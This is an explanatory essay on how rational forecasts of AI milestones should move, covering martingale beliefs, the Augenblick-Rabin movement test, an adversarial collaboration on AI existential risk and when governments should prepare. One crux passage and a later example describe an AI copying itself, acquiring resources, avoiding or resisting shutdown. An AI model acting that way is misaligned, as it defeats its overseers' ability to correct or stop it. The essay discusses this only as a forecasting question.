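A forecaster who gives a 40% chance that a milestone will arrive before 2030, but expects to say 60% after seeing next year's data, should say 60% today. A rational forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used this property to test AI agents by checking whether an agent's current belief predicted the direction of its next update.

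The rule applies to the average change, so the most likely change can still have a known direction. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in any year if it has not already arrived. At the start of 2027, its chance of arriving by the end of 2030 is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If 2027 passes without it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The forecast has an 80% chance of dropping ten points and a 20% chance of jumping to 100%, so the average is still 59%. The median date also moves a year later with each year that passes without the milestone, so a few such delays are not a sign of bad forecasting.

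AI forecasts have mostly moved earlier. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites a chart in which the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five, over only five years. Anyone who had expected that change should have shortened their own forecast immediately. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved earlier, and they consider the agreement stronger evidence than any one shift. But current forecasts already include those shifts, so the pattern justifies an even earlier date only if forecasters are still reacting too slowly, as they may be in mathematics and programming.

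### When new data widens the range

By the law of total variance, a forecaster's variance today equals the variance they expect to have left after seeing new data, plus the variance of what their mean date will be after seeing it. The second term can't be negative, so on average new data reduces variance or leaves it unchanged, though a particular result can increase it.

The AI Futures Project told a reader of its blog that a year of data should on average narrow its forecast for Automated Coder, "or else we're messing something up", but that the range could easily widen. If the milestone starts to look closer, or stays about as far away, the forecasters will probably become slightly more confident. If it starts to look further away, the uncertainty spreads over more years, partly because compute and research staff grow more slowly in the model's later years.

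In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a fast case, where the wait averages 2 years with a standard deviation of 1 year, and a 30% chance to a slow case, where it averages 20 years with a standard deviation of 10 years. A year's data will either raise the chance of the fast case to 90% or lower it to 40%. The increase must be 60% likely, because the average of the two possible updated chances, weighted by their likelihood, must equal the current 70% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%).

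| | Chance of the fast case | Average wait from today | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70% | 7.4 years | 99 | 9.9 years |
| Data favour the fast case | 90% | 3.8 years | 40 | 6.3 years |
| Data favour the slow case | 40% | 12.8 years | 138 | 11.8 years |

After the data arrive, the variance will be 79 on average, a fifth less than today's. But there is a 40% chance that the forecaster will be less certain in a year, even if they make no mistakes.

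Eli Lifland's forecasts have so far followed the first branch. Between December 2025 and August 2026, his median date for Automated Coder moved two and a half years earlier, and the gap between his 10th and 90th percentiles shrank from about 57 years to 43. Some of that narrowing may be because the project switched in August to dates that assume no slowdown.

### Movement should match learning

People who change their minds a lot should, on average, be learning a lot. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this idea into a test that needs only a record of someone's probabilities. The test measures movement by the squared change in the probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

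The proof takes two lines. If the probability goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster knows p in advance, and q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with a person who watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance of two heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

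Now take a forecaster who gives a milestone a 30% chance, then 40%, then 30% again and then 50%.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| 40% to 30% | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 30% to 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

The forecast moved by 0.06 in total, and its uncertainty rose by 0.04. On average, a rational forecaster's total movement equals the reduction in uncertainty, but one record like this is weak evidence of a fault. Any surprise that pushes a forecast towards 50% counts as excess movement, and rational people are sometimes surprised. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 30% and follows the question until it resolves has at most a 5% chance of moving by more than about 2.5 in total, so a total of 0.06 is unremarkable.

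A pattern that can't be detected in one record may be detectable across many. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin apply their main statistical test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take fifty records like the one above. An average excess of 0.10 across fifty independent records would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

In the 2019 draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and those whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second. Random errors in reporting a probability also add movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 1% too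 much once Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If that holds for AI, forecasters probably overreact to each new benchmark score and underreact to rare findings such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

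### What the published shifts can show

The test requires the forecaster's uncertainty as well as the forecast dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster if nobody knows how uncertain that forecaster was. A two-year shift is large if the forecaster's range covers three years but small if it covers forty. The forecasts must also all concern the same event.

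Lifland's published December 2025 percentiles for Automated Coder imply about a 30% chance by January 2030, assuming the chance rises evenly between the 10th and 50th percentiles. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance by the same date. This change is the last step in the table above, with an excess of 0.08.

It would take about 75 independent shifts of that size to reach a total movement of 3, and AI forecasts are far from independent. The AI Futures Project's three forecasters, for example, share a model and much of their data. Some of their movement also comes from redesigning the model, which moved their dates by years with little new evidence. The theory assumes forecasters have already worked out everything their evidence implies, so fixing a bug counts as excess movement even though the fix is sensible. Augenblick and Rabin also warn that other tests are better at finding a steady drift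 towards one answer, and a steady drift towards earlier dates is the most obvious feature of AI forecasts since 2020.

The theory is more useful for setting expectations. By January 2030 everyone will know whether Automated Coder arrived in time, so Lifland's uncertainty about that question, 0.25 in August 2026, has to fall to zero within about three years and five months. His expected total movement is therefore also 0.25. Spread evenly, that is 0.073 a year, or a typical yearly change of 27 percentage points. Anyone near 50% on a question like this should expect either to change their forecast substantially every year or to get most of the news near the end.

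### Looking for evidence that would change both sides' minds

Forecasters can try to speed this up by agreeing in advance which evidence would change their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 in an adversarial collaboration with 22 people. They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Their question was about risk, but the method could also work for forecasts of dates.

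In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and held regular one-to-one calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

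| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate contributed little even to the small convergence. The project took place just after the release of GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave the policy response to AI risk as the reason. Similarly, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the earlier tournament did not materially move either side.

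### How much a crux is worth

The main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. They then studied four in more depth. For each crux, a participant gave the probability of catastrophe, P(U), the probability that the crux event would happen, P(C), and the probability of catastrophe if it did, P(U|C). The probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen follows from the other three:

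P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

A question's value of information is how much learning the answer would change a participant's belief on average. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the project's public data set, includes a sceptic with the alias Eve, who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in the costliest cyberattacks by 2030 and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. If both happened, Eve would still say 3%, so the question had no value of information for Eve, even though the event would be alarming.

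Rosenberg and colleagues compare each crux with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half of each group, some crux was worth at least 5% to 10% as much as the oracle. They illustrate a crux of that value with the probabilities in the first four rows below. The last two rows give the crux's share of the oracle's value, measured first by Augenblick and Rabin's squared movement and then by entropy.

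| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Share of the oracle's value, squared movement | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Share of the oracle's value, entropy | 5% | 9% |

The sceptic's crux looks six times more valuable when measured by entropy than by squared movement, because entropy gives much more weight to changes in small probabilities, such as a rise from 1% to 3.4%.

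A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much learning the answer to a question would change the gap between two people's forecasts. The best crux on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

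The martingale rule helps to explain why the figure is so low. Each person's average future belief equals their present one, so if two people agree on how likely the crux event is, neither can expect the gap between their beliefs to shrink. They can expect it to shrink only if they disagree about how likely the event is. In an invented example, a concerned person at 25% gives the event a 60% chance, and would move to 35% if it happened and 10% if it did not. A sceptic at 1% gives it a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it did not. The gap is now 24 points, and would become 29.5 points if the event happened and 9.5 if it did not. Both expect it to shrink on average, the concerned person to 21.5 points and the sceptic to 11.5, because each thinks the other is more likely to be surprised.

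In the 2022 tournament, the experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments but still disagreed about extinction. There was therefore little reason to expect questions that resolve by 2030 to narrow that disagreement much. The Forecasting Research Institute also argues that if any single question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

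### Why the two sides barely moved

The sceptics' low starting point probably mattered more than misunderstanding. By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group put them. But someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already contributes the full 0.1% to their average. Rosenberg and colleagues add that events before 2030 may reveal little about 2100, that the project may have missed better questions, and that people may read the same event differently. For example, a sceptic who hears that an AI "resisted shutdown" may picture a technicality, while a concerned person pictures a serious incident.

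The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But their median forecasts for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

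Beliefs often change little even when the evidence is experimental. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 completed adversarial collaborations. About 34% said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. The collaborations usually led to a better understanding of the problem but no clear winner. The survey did not include scholars who had abandoned a collaboration, so the true record may be worse.

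The method applies to forecasts of AI dates better than the numbers do. Ege Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a 20% chance, so he can, without contradicting himself, give up to a 40% chance that he will later say 50%. Evidence could therefore change his forecast far more than it could change the sceptics'. The question also resolves in two years instead of 77. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about near-term research automation, which is the kind of disagreement a convergent crux needs. But the participants found that progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux for risk, and the same may be true of dates, since both men expect capabilities to keep improving.

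Dates also make it easier to compare a study with waiting. Suppose a forecaster gives Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030, and thinks a good experiment has a 30% chance of finding a high coding uplift. That finding would raise the forecast to 70%, and any other result would lower it to 41%. The expected squared movement from the study is 0.017, or 7% of the total uncertainty. The expected squared movement from an average year of ordinary news is 0.073, more than four times as much. The study is still useful because its results could arrive within months, and the year's news will come anyway.

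### Waiting has a price

Ord argues against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve, because it will probably last until AI is about to transform the world, or already has, and by then only hasty responses will be possible. He also warns officials against picking whichever plausible date suits them, and compares those who do to a mayor who ignores a volcano because experts give it only a 20% chance of erupting next year.

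To see when waiting is worthwhile, suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that powerful AI will arrive soon. Preparing costs 10 units, and being unprepared for it would cause a loss of 100. If the government waits a year, it will know for certain whether powerful AI is coming soon, but preparations that start late may not work as well.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Prepare now | 10 |
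| Wait, if late preparation prevents half of the loss | 0.3 × (10 + 50) = 18 |
| Wait, if late preparation prevents 90% of the loss | 0.3 × (10 + 10) = 6 |
| Never prepare | 30 |

Even if a year's wait brought perfect information, waiting would be better only if late preparation prevented more than about 77% of the loss. Real information will be much less complete. The calculation favours acting early on measures that take a long time, such as training inspectors or passing a law, and waiting on those a government can carry out quickly.

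Ord mainly advises planning for a wide range of dates. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He recommends governments hedge against early arrival by giving it more weight than its probability alone would justify. He suspects people who already work on AI risk may be doing this too much.

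Long projects keep much of their value under such a forecast. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. But it keeps at most 35% to 65% if the AI Futures Project's November odds for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything are right and such AI would make the book useless.

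Critics reply that even a broad forecast should lead most people to focus on early dates, because effort matters more if AI comes soon. Fewer people are working on the problem now, as Ord accepts. It is also easier to plan for a world that resembles today's, and an early arrival is probably more dangerous. Work aimed at early dates often remains useful if AI comes late, while a ten-year project helps little if AI comes in three years. The next table shows what share of the total value of effort comes from the early case, depending on how likely that case is and how much more effort matters there.

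| Chance that AI comes early | Effort counts equally | Effort counts three times as much if AI comes early |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

Someone who gives the early case 20% can therefore reasonably put close to half of their effort into it. The threefold multiplier is invented, and estimating the real one requires a judgment about politics and institutions that can't be made from compute trends and benchmarks. Ord's broader point still holds, because even at 50% and a threefold multiplier, a quarter of the value lies in the later dates. A community can divide its work accordingly, although one person may do better by specialising.

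Sarma and colleagues, who take defence planning as their model, likewise advise against waiting for consensus. They suggest timing each policy by the evidence that bears on it. For example, safety measures should respond to what AI can do, and help for workers can respond to changes in the job market. Agencies should also decide in advance which observations will make them reassess, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects without help or doing more than half of AI research.

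Setting triggers in advance should also help with the two errors that Augenblick and colleagues found, because an agency with set triggers has less reason to react to every new model and less excuse for ignoring a large change. But a trigger has to leave enough time to respond. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would go from two-week tasks to tasks that take a full working year in about 17 months. An agency that needs two years to prepare would have to act on an earlier signal, and AI can already do some of METR's tasks that take more than a week.
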